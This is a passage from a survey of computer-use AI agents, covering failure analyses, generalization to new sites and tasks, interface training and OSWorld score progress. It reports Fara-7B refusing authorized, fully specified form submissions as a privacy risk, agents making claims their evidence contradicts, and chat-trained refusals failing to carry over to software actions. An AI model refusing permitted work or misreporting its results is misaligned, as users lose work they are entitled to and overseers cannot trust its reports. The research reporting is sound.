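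In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the earliest-error rule to 204 failed OSWorld attempts. Annotators started from the final failure and worked backward to the first step that introduced a new mistake, ignoring steps that only carried an earlier one forward. In one task, the agent had to make a line chart of monthly sales but produced points without lines. The annotators traced this to step 21, where the agent treated "Points and Lines" as selected although the screen showed "Points Only". Someone who saw only the finished chart might have concluded that the agent had ignored the instruction.

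Of the 204 failures, 110 were attributed to reasoning and control, 36 to perception, 25 to grounding and interaction, and 13 to the environment or the benchmark. The other 20 were impossible tasks that the agent had attempted anyway. Before discussing a case, two annotators chose the same step 85.8% of the time and the same broad category 94.6% of the time. However, they could see a model's proposed diagnosis while they worked, which may have raised their agreement.

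Zhang and colleagues then tested whether correcting the first error would make a failed attempt succeed. They restored 144 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the point just before the error and let the agent continue. It completed 13.9% of the tasks when it received only the history of the earlier attempt, and 31.9% when it also received the human diagnosis and correction. With the diagnosis, it avoided the original error in 75 attempts but made a new critical error in 46 of those. So the earliest error is often only one of several that could have caused the failure.

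Automatic diagnosis was much less reliable. The best version found the exact step in 29.2% of these attempts, and both the step and the detailed cause in 19.4%.

### The causes in the 2026 audit

The July 2026 audit also blamed the earliest error that made an attempt unsuccessful. These are its labels for the 122 real failures.

| Group | Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No-op repetition | 36 | 29.5% |
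| Feedback | Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Feedback | Missed or wrong verification | 4 | 3.3% |
| Planning | Planning loop | 20 | 16.4% |
| Planning | Broke the task's specification | 18 | 14.8% |
| Planning | Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution | Grounding error | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution | Wrong command or arguments | 6 | 4.9% |
| Execution | Lost earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
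| | Other cause | 6 | 4.9% |
| | Evidence fits several groups | 8 | 6.6% |

In the clearest example of no-op repetition, an agent on WorkArena clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

The audit separates two kinds of repetition. In a planning loop, the agent can't come up with another approach. In no-op repetition, it has a workable plan but doesn't detect that its action had no effect. The two can look identical on the screen, so reviewers have to infer which one occurred from the agent's reasoning.

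Planning loops and no-op repetition together account for 56 failures, or 46%. Reviewers labeled slightly more failures as feedback errors (39.3%) than as planning errors (35.2%). If they had counted all 20 planning loops as no-op repetition, feedback errors would have made up 55.7% of failures and planning errors 18.9%. The finding that agents often repeat themselves is therefore much more reliable than the finding about which group of errors is larger.

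The agreement figures call for similar caution. They use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random, in the same proportions it actually used. The two models gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time, but because most attempts were real failures, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Their kappa was 0.71 for verdicts and only 0.41 for causes.

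On the 104 trajectories that people reviewed, agreement between the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These trajectories include every case on which the models disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on a typical sample. Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the benchmark's verdicts in this set wrong, the lowest share of any reviewer, while one of the human groups had the highest, at 20.2%.

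### Why the WebVoyager shares can't be compared

He et al. (2024) published an earlier and very different breakdown of failures. They reviewed 300 WebVoyager tasks and gave each failed attempt one main reason. The percentages are consistent with 133 failures. The last column shows which of the audit's categories might cover the same errors.

| WebVoyager category | Share | What it includes | Possible audit labels |
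|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation stuck | 44.4% | Running out of steps after vague searches, useless scrolling or repeated mistakes | No-op repetition, planning loop, grounding error |
| Visual grounding issue | 24.8% | Choosing a neighboring element, misreading symbols, missing a small change on the screen | Grounding error, missed verification |
| Hallucination | 21.8% | Accepting a partly correct answer, typing in the wrong box | Broken specification, grounding error |
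| Prompt misalignment | 9.0% | Giving no usable command, or stopping while admitting the task is unfinished | Wrong command, stopped too early |

Grounding errors made up 24.8% of failures in WebVoyager in 2024 and 7.4% in the audit in 2026, but these figures don't establish a decline because the two studies classify errors differently. WebVoyager's grounding category includes missed changes on the screen, which would be a feedback problem in the audit's categories, but excludes typing in the wrong box, which falls under WebVoyager's hallucination category. WebVoyager's "navigation stuck" category mainly describes how an attempt ended, so it can hide an earlier grounding error.

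The attempts differ too. WebVoyager used GPT-4V on live websites, with numbered boxes on the screenshots and a limit of 15 steps. The audit combined several agents on websites, business software and desktops, with different observations and step limits. A low step limit alone can make a slow attempt count as "stuck". Even for the same agent, the share of grounding errors could fall only because another kind of failure became more common.

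The same failures can yield different categories. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read attempts from one pool in four random orders, building its own list of causes each time. Three of the runs ended early, and no category name appeared in more than one list. The categories overlapped more in meaning, but each list covered only 15% to 28% of the detailed causes in the human scheme.

Studies can still report different rates when they use the same benchmark and the same rule for blame. Zhang and colleagues attributed 10 of their 204 OSWorld failures (4.9%) to a faulty task or checker, while the audit found wrong verdicts in 10 of 57 (17.5%). The two studies used different agents and gave reviewers different instructions. The audit's reviewers first had to decide whether the agent had failed at all, whereas the CUADebug annotators looked for the step that caused the failure.

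## How well performance carries over to new tasks and websites

A controller that has ordered two blue A5 notebooks correctly can meet something new in at least six ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Values | The customer wants six red A6 notebooks |
| Combination | The customer wants the notebooks and then a refund for last month's pens |
| Wording | "Place the order after changing the address to the office" |
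| Website | A different stationery shop sells the notebooks |
| Subject area | The customer wants a train ticket |
| Interface | The same shop has moved its address menu into a pop-up window |

Success with one kind of change is a poor guide to success with another, and most studies test only one or two.

### New values and other people's data

Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's 812 tasks from 241 templates that had blanks for details such as a name or a product. They then checked whether the models could complete every variant of a template, each with the blanks filled in differently. The GPT models completed at least one variant for 61 templates. GPT-4 completed all the variants for only four of these, and GPT-3.5 for none.

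Part of the inconsistency arises because some variants are harder than others. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires finding and copying several. GPT-4's successes were also concentrated in certain templates. It completed about 117 tasks, which would have covered about 98 templates if they had been spread at random over templates with 3.4 variants each, but they covered at most 61. GPT-4 was therefore more likely to complete a variant if it completed another from the same template, though this was far from certain.

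*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tested six open-weight models, several of them trained to operate interfaces, on the same requests from different users. The phone apps were filled with content to suit each user's profile. The models completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks, but only 16.7% to 25.8% when a task had to be completed for every user to count. Some of that drop is unavoidable under a stricter rule, but someone choosing an assistant for a whole company would care about the lower figure.

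The models struggled most on screens that show a user's own content, where their subgoal success rate was 7.0 to 15.4 percentage points lower than on screens that look the same for everyone, such as common menus. They often chose the wrong item, especially when they had to navigate further before the right one appeared. In the notebook shop, for example, "Office" is visible as soon as the menu opens if the customer has two saved addresses. If the customer has fifteen, the controller may see "Old office" first and have to scroll to find "Office".

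Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1% but did not make the model more consistent. The share of tasks it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%.

### Joining tasks that models could already do

In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) built a test called CompWoB by combining MiniWoB's small synthetic tasks into 50 longer ones. They sorted 65 base tasks by how often earlier agents had completed them, then joined two to eight, mostly easy ones, to make each longer task. For example, an agent might have to tick some boxes, enter a password and close a dialog. The words "and then" link the instructions, and the agent succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

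The researchers ran three existing agents with GPT-3.5, with 100 attempts at each task. One agent criticizes and rewrites its own plan, another writes the plan as a Python program and revises it after errors, and the third translates the page or the instruction into a simpler form. The researchers also tested three models of up to three billion parameters, fine-tuned only on the base tasks. Another version of the tasks reversed the order of the wording without changing what the agent had to do, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button".

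| Agents | Base tasks | Joined tasks | Joined, wording reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, GPT-3.5 on the joined tasks (average of three) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned (average of three) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4 with self-criticism | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |

Multiplying success rates, as in the earlier notebook-order calculation, cannot explain the drop in the first row. If an agent completes each base task 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete a string of eight 61% of the time. Most CompWoB tasks have only two or three parts, yet the prompted agents' success rate on the benchmark was only 24.9%.

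The fine-tuned models also did worse when tasks were combined. The best of them, HTML-T5++, had a success rate of 100%, to the nearest percent, on every base task in the easy group. Its success rate was 73.9% on pairs of easy tasks and 61.5% on CompWoB as a whole.

Prompted agents often left out steps. One agent was told to click button ONE, then button TWO, and then select three items and submit. It never clicked button ONE, tried to type into button TWO, and selected a fourth item that was not in the instructions. Another agent had to enter a password in two boxes, but it planned to type the password twice without clicking into either box. GPT-4 skipped fewer steps but made more small mistakes, such as looking for a button called "Submit" when the page had "submit".

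Furuta and colleagues call their test zero-shot because the agents saw no demonstration of a joined task. But most of the prompts contained worked examples of base tasks, which the researchers made sure matched. The best GPT-3.5 agent had examples of the first two parts of each task and reached a success rate of only 28.7%. The researchers suspect that the examples, which all give instructions in the order of execution, led agents to follow reversed instructions from left to right. One agent, asked to select an item after entering a password, selected the item first.

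Success also fell as instructions got longer (a correlation of −0.58) and as the page's HTML became more deeply nested (−0.43). The length of the HTML correlated less strongly with success. Combining tasks lengthens the instruction and adds to the page, so some of the drop attributed to combining them may come from length.

GPT-4 averaged 56.0%, but its results varied widely by type of task. It completed 71.5% of the pairs of easy tasks and 57.0% of the triples, but only 11.6% of the tasks in which the page changes partway, such as logging in and then forwarding an email. HTML-T5++ completed 69.8% of those. There were only five such tasks, and GPT-4 never completed three of them, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is very large. The self-criticism agent writes its whole plan before acting, when it can see only the first page, and afterwards adjusts individual actions. The fine-tuned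 models choose each action from the current page. That difference could produce much of the gap, regardless of the underlying model's capabilities.

The GPT models in this study date from 2023, and current agents do far better on combined tasks. In WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about ten points lower on tasks that span several sites than on single-site tasks. The two groups of tasks also differ in length and content, so the gap only roughly measures how much combining tasks still lowers performance.

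### Familiar sites, new sites and new subject areas

Mind2Web varies the website instead. Its training set has 1,009 tasks on 73 sites in the cleaned version that Zheng and colleagues used. Its test sets contain new tasks on those sites, tasks on ten new sites in the same subject areas, and tasks from two subject areas that the training set omits. The table gives step success rates, with GPT-4 tested on only 30 tasks per column.

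| Model | New tasks on familiar sites | New sites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4V, prompted | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted, text only | 32.3% | 27.0% | 29.7% |

The fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL scored 14.6 points lower on new subject areas than on familiar sites, while GPT-4V scored 3.4 points lower. Zheng and colleagues concluded that prompting large models generalizes better to unseen sites, while fine-tuning keeps an advantage on sites in the training data. The fine-tuned model still outscored GPT-4V in every column, so these results favored prompting only in the smaller loss. On live websites, as described earlier, GPT-4V also completed far more tasks.

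"Familiar" in this table applies only to the fine-tuned model, FLAN-T5-XL. GPT-4V had no training on Mind2Web's recordings, and any of the websites may have appeared in its pretraining data. Its drop to 32.4% on the ten new sites suggests that those sites were harder. If differences in difficulty lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, unfamiliarity accounts for about 4.6 of the 12.4 points that FLAN-T5-XL lost on new sites, and about 11.2 of the 14.6 it lost on new subject areas.

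This estimate is rough because GPT-4V received its candidate elements from a ranking model that had been trained on Mind2Web. If the ranking model did worse on unfamiliar sites, it would have lowered GPT-4V's score there too. When a person instead found the elements that GPT-4V described, GPT-4V scored slightly higher on new sites than on familiar ones. This is consistent with the ranking model having lowered the score on new sites, but the samples were again only 30 tasks.

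### Why fine-tuning helped with one kind of novelty more than another

Fine-tuned models lost much less performance than prompted ones on CompWoB, but the prompted model lost less on Mind2Web. Both results can be right because CompWoB recombines familiar tasks, while Mind2Web's harder test sets use unfamiliar websites and subject areas. HTML-T5++ was trained on 282,000 recorded attempts at base tasks, so it could already handle the password boxes and dialogs in CompWoB very well and only had to do so in a new sequence. A model fine-tuned on 73 websites has no comparable examples for a site with different menus in an unfamiliar subject area. It has to rely on what it learned in pretraining, and a large general model has learned more.

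Results on CompWoB's reversed instructions support this explanation. The pages and necessary actions stay the same, but the wording changes in a way that the training instructions had not covered. The fine-tuned models lost 43% of their successes, and the prompted GPT-3.5 agents lost 28%. With the original wording, the fine-tuned HTML-T5++ had been ahead of GPT-4, but on the reversed instructions GPT-4 reached 43.5% and no fine-tuned model got above 34.3%.

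The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to generalization. CompWoB's main comparison used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4V. The CompWoB figures count whole tasks, while the Mind2Web figures count single steps. The prompted agents in CompWoB often worked from a plan made in advance, while SeeAct used each new page as input. The CompWoB results therefore don't show that prompting works badly on combined tasks in general, nor do the Mind2Web results show that a prompted model performs equally well on any website.

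### What a high score on one benchmark predicts

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager's live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new collection of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people judged each attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 56.3%. The other four, including the SeeAct agent from 2024, completed between 28.0% and 30.7%.

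Some agents may never have had the ability that their WebVoyager scores implied, so they did not necessarily fail to transfer it. To test for shortcuts, Xue and colleagues built an agent that could only search Google, open a result and look for the answer. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the new test, the researchers started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google. WebVoyager's lenient automatic judge, described earlier, may also have inflated the scores.

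Wrong or missing filters and sorting, a kind of error described earlier, accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. It had particular trouble with numerical limits and dates. The agents' average success rate dropped by 31.6 percentage points from easy tasks to medium ones, and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Newer systems, including Microsoft's Webwright, have since done better on these tasks.

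Websites also change over time. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web when the dataset was about two years old, and 47% had become impossible or had an outdated recorded route. A controller trained on recordings of a shopping site may therefore have to operate a partly different site by the time anyone uses it.

Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026), in *WebDS*, found even larger drops. Their benchmark has 870 tasks on 29 websites, many of them official sources of statistics, and an agent may have to find a dataset, download it, calculate something and write a report. Browser Use, an open-source harness, had reached 81.1% on WebVoyager with GPT-4o, but with the same model it scored about 13% on WebDS. The paper's introduction gives the score as 13.2%, while its results table gives 12.9% and assigns the 13.2% to Qwen2.5-72B. AgentOccam, which uses a simplified set of commands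 and observations, fell from 45.7% on WebArena to 4.8% on WebDS.

| Agent on WebDS | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 11.3% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 21.9% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 12.9% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5.1 | 38.1% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

New websites explain only part of the drop in performance. WebDS reuses WebArena's copies of a shop and a forum but sets different tasks. AgentOccam had been tested and refined on those same sites, yet it completed only 2.2% of the WebDS tasks in the category for shops and forums. The new kind of task must account for much of the drop, and so must a harness that suited the old kind.

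Browser Use with GPT-4o also failed 78% of the easy tasks, which need one website and no tools, so complexity does not fully explain the failures. Some errors were basic. One agent went to the American Physical Therapy Association when it needed the American Public Transportation Association. Another could not get a count of an artist's releases from MusicBrainz, a music database, and used a Wikipedia figure for something different. Six people with data-science experience completed about 90% of their tasks, with up to 30 minutes for each, so most of the tasks were feasible. The comparison with the agents is somewhat uneven, though, because the people attempted only tasks with a reference answer.

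*GTA* found a similar contrast in 2026. Agents that completed up to 82% of WebVoyager's tasks often scored below 20% to 30% on the paper's own websites. They did worse still on tasks that required two sites, completing 12.5% of those joining Mayo Clinic and WebMD, two sources of medical information, and 4.2% of those joining Drugs.com and the pharmacy chain CVS. Such comparisons are good at exposing an inflated score, but they can't easily show what caused the drop because, as in WebDS, the sites, the tasks and the scoring all changed at once.

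### The same task on an altered interface

A cleaner test changes the website but keeps the instruction and the condition for success the same. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) does this with realistic changes that a competent user can recover from. Six agents lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points, and each failed between 39.6% and 68.0% of the tasks it had completed on the unmodified site. The second range probably overstates the effect of the changes slightly, since agents sometimes fail a task on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

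People's pass rate on 140 tasks also fell on the altered sites, by 10.0 points on the first attempt and by 5.7 when they repeated the task. Part of the agents' loss therefore comes from interfaces that are harder for anyone to use. Subtracting the human first-attempt loss leaves roughly 8 to 18 points specific to the agents.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on clean and disturbed versions of 207 web and phone tasks, using 42 kinds of disturbance. All seven did worse on the disturbed versions. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had up to ten steps per attempt and passed a task if any of three attempts succeeded.

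| What the disturbance affects | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|
| Timing, such as an incoming phone call | 35.3% |
| Meaning, such as contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Responses to actions, such as altered controls | 23.1% |
| Appearance, such as a different text size | 16.0% |

Changes in appearance affected task completion least, which is perhaps surprising given how much of the research on these agents concerns finding the right control. A button that has moved or changed color is still in the next screenshot. After a delay or an interruption, the screenshot may not yet show the result of the last action, so the model plans from an outdated state. Visual changes caused the largest differences between the agents' action sequences on clean and disturbed screens, but the agents more often found another way to finish.

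The same model's performance under disturbances depended heavily on the harness. Among the web agents running on GPT-5.5, the share of successes lost ranged from 13.8% to 42.9%. Two phone agents, also on GPT-5.5, each completed 14 of 35 clean tasks (40.0%). With disturbances, one completed nine (25.7%) and the other three (8.6%). The sample is small, but the clean scores did not predict this difference. Wu and colleagues found no single design feature that explained it. Agents that clicked by coordinates generally withstood visual changes better than those that picked from a list of elements, but the agents differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the coordinates.

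The useless repetition discussed earlier also becomes more common on altered sites. In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of attempts on clean sites contained the same action at least twice in a row. In two settings that changed the meaning of parts of the interface, the share was about 96%, and the total number of repeats roughly tripled. The clean figure is already high because some repetition is harmless, such as scrolling down twice. The increase suggests that agents kept applying a procedure that had stopped working.

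A still narrower experiment would change only one control. *WebPageBench* (2026) has a switch for this, so an agent has to choose the same date once in a pop-up calendar and once in the browser's built-in date field. Any consistent difference in success must then come from the control. For the notebook shop's delivery date, this test could show whether a model fails because it misinterprets "next Friday" or because it cannot operate the calendar.

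All these tests modify familiar kinds of sites and apps, so they do not show how an agent would handle a program that was entirely absent from its training. Outsiders rarely know which programs were absent from the training of the leading commercial models.

### Do refusals carry over from chat to actions?

Chat training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, usually ones where the text of the reply would be harmful. When the same model operates software, the harm comes from the combined effect of a series of clicks, each of which can look ordinary. A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may therefore still carry it out in software, so a high refusal rate in conversation doesn't establish that the model is safe to use as a controller. For this reason, researchers have built separate suites of plainly harmful tasks for websites, phones and desktops. The most direct comparison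 would give one model the same harmful request twice, once as a chat message and once as a task with working controls.

An agent's safety can depend on the interface even when the request is harmless. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of attempts on clean screens and 78.6% on disturbed ones.

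## What training on interfaces changes

If a model stops making a kind of error after it is trained to operate software, the earlier errors were probably due to lack of practice. If the error persists, it may have another cause, or the training may not have covered it.

### Practice on simulated phones

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares a small model trained on Android phone tasks with GPT-4V, which was only prompted. Some tasks were everyday searches, such as finding a restaurant's menu. Others involved navigating five American shopping sites, for example by searching Costco for a product and opening the first result.

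The small model, AutoUI, has 1.3 billion parameters and had already learned from recordings of people using phones. It receives the last two screenshots and replies with a tap at certain coordinates, a swipe, some text or a button such as Back. The researchers let it practice on simulated phones, up to 64 at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged from the screenshots whether it had completed each task, with an average error rate of 2.8% measured against people's judgments. Training then worked in four steps:

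1. The model attempts a task and earns a reward *r* of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. One small network predicts from the instruction alone how likely the model is to succeed, *V*(*c*). The researchers keep the attempts with the highest *r* − *V*(*c*), which are successes at tasks that the model usually fails.
3. Another network predicts the chance of success from the instruction and the current screen, *V*(*s*). Each action before the last gets the score *A* = *w* + (1 − *w*)(*V*(*s*ₕ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₕ)). The weight *w* is 0 in a failed attempt, and in a successful one it grows as the end approaches.
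4. The researchers discard actions that score below 1/*H*, where *H* is the step limit, and train the model to reproduce the rest.

Suppose the model opens the wrong page during an attempt that eventually succeeds. Its predicted chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2, then returns to 0.6 when it presses Back. If *w* is 0.1 for both actions, opening the wrong page scores 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.26 and pressing Back scores 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46. With a limit of 20 steps, the cutoff is 0.05, so the model learns to press Back without learning to open the wrong page.

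The table gives success rates on 96 test tasks of each kind.

| Agent | Searches | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, prompted, with numbered controls | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4V, prompted, after exploring the phone | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| CogAgent (18 billion parameters), trained on recordings | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| AutoUI, trained on recordings | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| AutoUI, also trained on all its own successes | 61.5% | 57.8% |
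| AutoUI, trained with DigiRL | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Most of the gain came from training AutoUI to imitate its own successful attempts, which raised its score on the shopping tasks from 17.7% to 57.8%. The more selective method added another 9.4 points.

People then sorted the failures into three types: ending at the wrong goal, getting stuck midway and failing to recover from a mistake. GPT-4V mostly failed by reaching a relevant but wrong page and taking it for the right one. In one attempt to search Newegg, an electronics shop, it typed the query into Google, tapped the "x" that clears the search box instead of the search button, and then treated Google's search box as Newegg's. The failure began with a grounding error, but GPT-4V didn't try again because it had misidentified the page.

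Before reinforcement learning, AutoUI mostly failed to recover from its mistakes. When asked about a restaurant's menu, it accidentally opened voice input and stayed there until it ran out of steps. Reinforcement learning reduced all three types of failure, but it reduced failures to recover most consistently, probably because recordings of people doing a task correctly seldom show how to get out of voice input, while a model that practices will open it by accident and sometimes find the way back.

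This comparison gives the trained model a large advantage. It practiced on the same five shops and kinds of instruction used in the test, while GPT-4V explored the phone only briefly, if at all. The benefit also faded as websites changed. A version trained in the first days of June 2024 performed gradually worse between June 7 and 11, while one that continued training did not decline.

### Learning from a stronger model

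Practice is slow, and on live shopping sites it can lead to real orders. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, developed at Microsoft, in which small models learn from a stronger model's attempts. The stronger model, GPT-5.4, carried out tasks on live websites and on six simulated services, including email and a calendar. The researchers kept an attempt only if checks found that it reached a correct result, wasted few steps and asked the user where necessary. They then trained three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight chat model, to reproduce the reasoning and actions in those attempts.

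The largest, with 27 billion parameters, completed 72.3% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5.4. The study groups errors into wrong selections, false statements, faults in execution, mishandled permissions, unrequested side effects and faulty commands, each with subtypes. Here are some of the subtypes on Online-Mind2Web. The percentages appear to be out of the attempts in which an automatic judge found at least one error, and an attempt can have several errors.

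| Error | Fara-1.5, 4B | Fara-1.5, 9B | Fara-1.5, 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part of the task undone | 78.9% | 76.3% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| Clicked outside the intended control | 45.4% | 46.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Made a claim that the evidence contradicts | 41.2% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| Used a wrong value or broke a constraint | 36.2% | 33.8% | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| Had the information but did not deliver it | 24.7% | 24.4% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
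| Gave a command with invalid arguments | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Invalid commands have almost disappeared, even from a model with 4 billion parameters. In 2023, they ended many attempts by much larger chat models in AgentBench. Imitation should teach exact notation well, because the notation is easy to demonstrate and has the same form on every website.

Training did much less to reduce false claims. In flawed attempts, the 27B model contradicted the evidence 2.7 times as often as the model it had learned from. It did so as often as the 4B model on this benchmark, though it did somewhat better than the 4B model on the study's other two. Part of the reason may be that the training examples were attempts that had passed the checks, so they would rarely have shown an agent admitting that it had fallen short. The study doesn't test this explanation.

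The columns also cover different sets of attempts. GPT-5.4 fails less often, and the tasks it still gets wrong are probably harder, so it may click more accurately than the 27B model despite its 31.0% for missed clicks. The label "Left part of the task undone" is so broad that it would fit most failed attempts, whatever caused them.

Trained models still lose track of constraints, as untrained models do. In one test, the 9B model had to find five early-application jobs in Madison, Wisconsin. It searched LinkedIn, noted the listings as it scrolled and returned five, but one was in Verona, a different town.

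Interface training can also cause failures. Microsoft's earlier model, Fara-7B, had learned never to take an irreversible step, such as paying or submitting a form. Awadallah and colleagues tested it on forms where the user had supplied all the information and given permission to submit. It completed none of them and refused nearly all as a privacy risk, even when the prompt contained the new rules. A model trained on about 8,000 form-filling examples, many of which included questions to the user, reached roughly 80%. Fara-7B would probably have abandoned the notebook order at the checkout because of its interface training.

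### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The companies behind the leading chat models have published much less about their training. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without internet access, on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the model generalized to other software. It also corrected itself and retried when it ran into obstacles.

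As part of this training, the model learned to count pixels to calculate how far to move the cursor. Anthropic called accurate counting critical. A model that can turn "click Search" into a position in one program can probably do so in another, which may explain why narrow training helped so widely.

Anthropic didn't report how far the skill generalized or compare the model with an identical one without the training. The new model completed only 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks, though this was about twice the 7.7% of the next best model working from screenshots. It couldn't yet drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. During a recorded demonstration, it accidentally stopped the recording and lost the footage.

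OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced the model behind Operator. The model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning, and it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, 58.1% in WebArena and 87% in WebVoyager.

OpenAI also ran individual requests ten times each. The agent succeeded every time at creating a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do program. It succeeded four times at entering text and then formatting it in an unfamiliar HTML editor. OpenAI wrote that the agent struggled with interfaces it had rarely used in training and often used trial and error. The editor task also required precise text editing, which OpenAI named as another weakness, so unfamiliarity may not explain all six failures.

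Hints could make up for some of the missing practice. When asked to find a London concert hall that met several conditions, the agent succeeded in three of ten attempts. It succeeded in eight of ten when the request gave exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters.

The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic stressed how far basic skills generalize, while OpenAI's example concerns the layout and procedures of a particular program.

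### OSWorld from 12% to 86%

OSWorld has the longest record of progress on desktop software. The 2024 figure comes from Xie and colleagues, and the next two come from the companies. The later results come from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, where Yutori, a company that develops web agents, reproduces scores that the benchmark's team has verified.

| Date | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
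|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best model in the original study | 15 | 12.24% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not given | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Not given | 38.1% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Claude Fable 5 scored well above the 72.36% of tasks that people completed in the original study. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that wraps a model in a more elaborate harness and can also write code, reached 90.2%.

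Some of the rise comes from longer step limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. At the original limit of 15, the rise from 2024 to October 2025 would be about 31 points instead of 51. But a weak model gains little from a longer limit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight chat model, completed 4.4% with 15 steps and 5.0% with 100. The ability to use additional steps is therefore part of the progress.

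The setup also affects the score. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) reports that moving the desktop's dock from the left side of the screen to the right improved performance, so OpenAI made that change. The verified leaderboard links OpenAI's computer-use-preview to the same announcement but lists its best score as 31.3%, below the 38.1% that OpenAI reported. The dock is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the step limits and tasks may also have differed.

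A high OSWorld score also may not reflect skill at using a graphical interface. According to Epoch AI, a research group, about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, and an agent can do another 30% largely through terminal commands and Python scripts. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which is consistent with the wrong OSWorld verdicts described in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

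### Workflows of several hundred actions

After the leading models passed 80% on OSWorld, its developers built a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0*. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow.

In one workflow, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through. Only the user can resolve one inconsistency, and a simulated user is available to answer questions.

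Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent can earn partial credit without completing it. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows in full and had a partial-credit score of 54.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 later completed 41.7%, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists its partial-credit score as 77.9%. If both of its scores come from the same attempts, it earned about 62% of the available credit on the workflows it didn't complete:

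(77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) ≈ 0.62.

The same calculation gives about 43% for Opus 4.8.

As on OSWorld-Pro, completion rates and partial-credit scores can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 completes 44.33% of workflows according to the leaderboard cited earlier, slightly more than Fable 5.1, but its partial-credit score of 70.6% is lower. These scores come from different reports, and the settings may not match.

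Settings greatly affect scores on this benchmark. The table shows partial-credit scores for GPT-5.5, which could group several actions into one step, and Claude Opus 4.7, which could not.

| Step limit | GPT-5.5, grouped actions | Claude Opus 4.7, single actions |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 46.7% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 49.5% | 49.1% |

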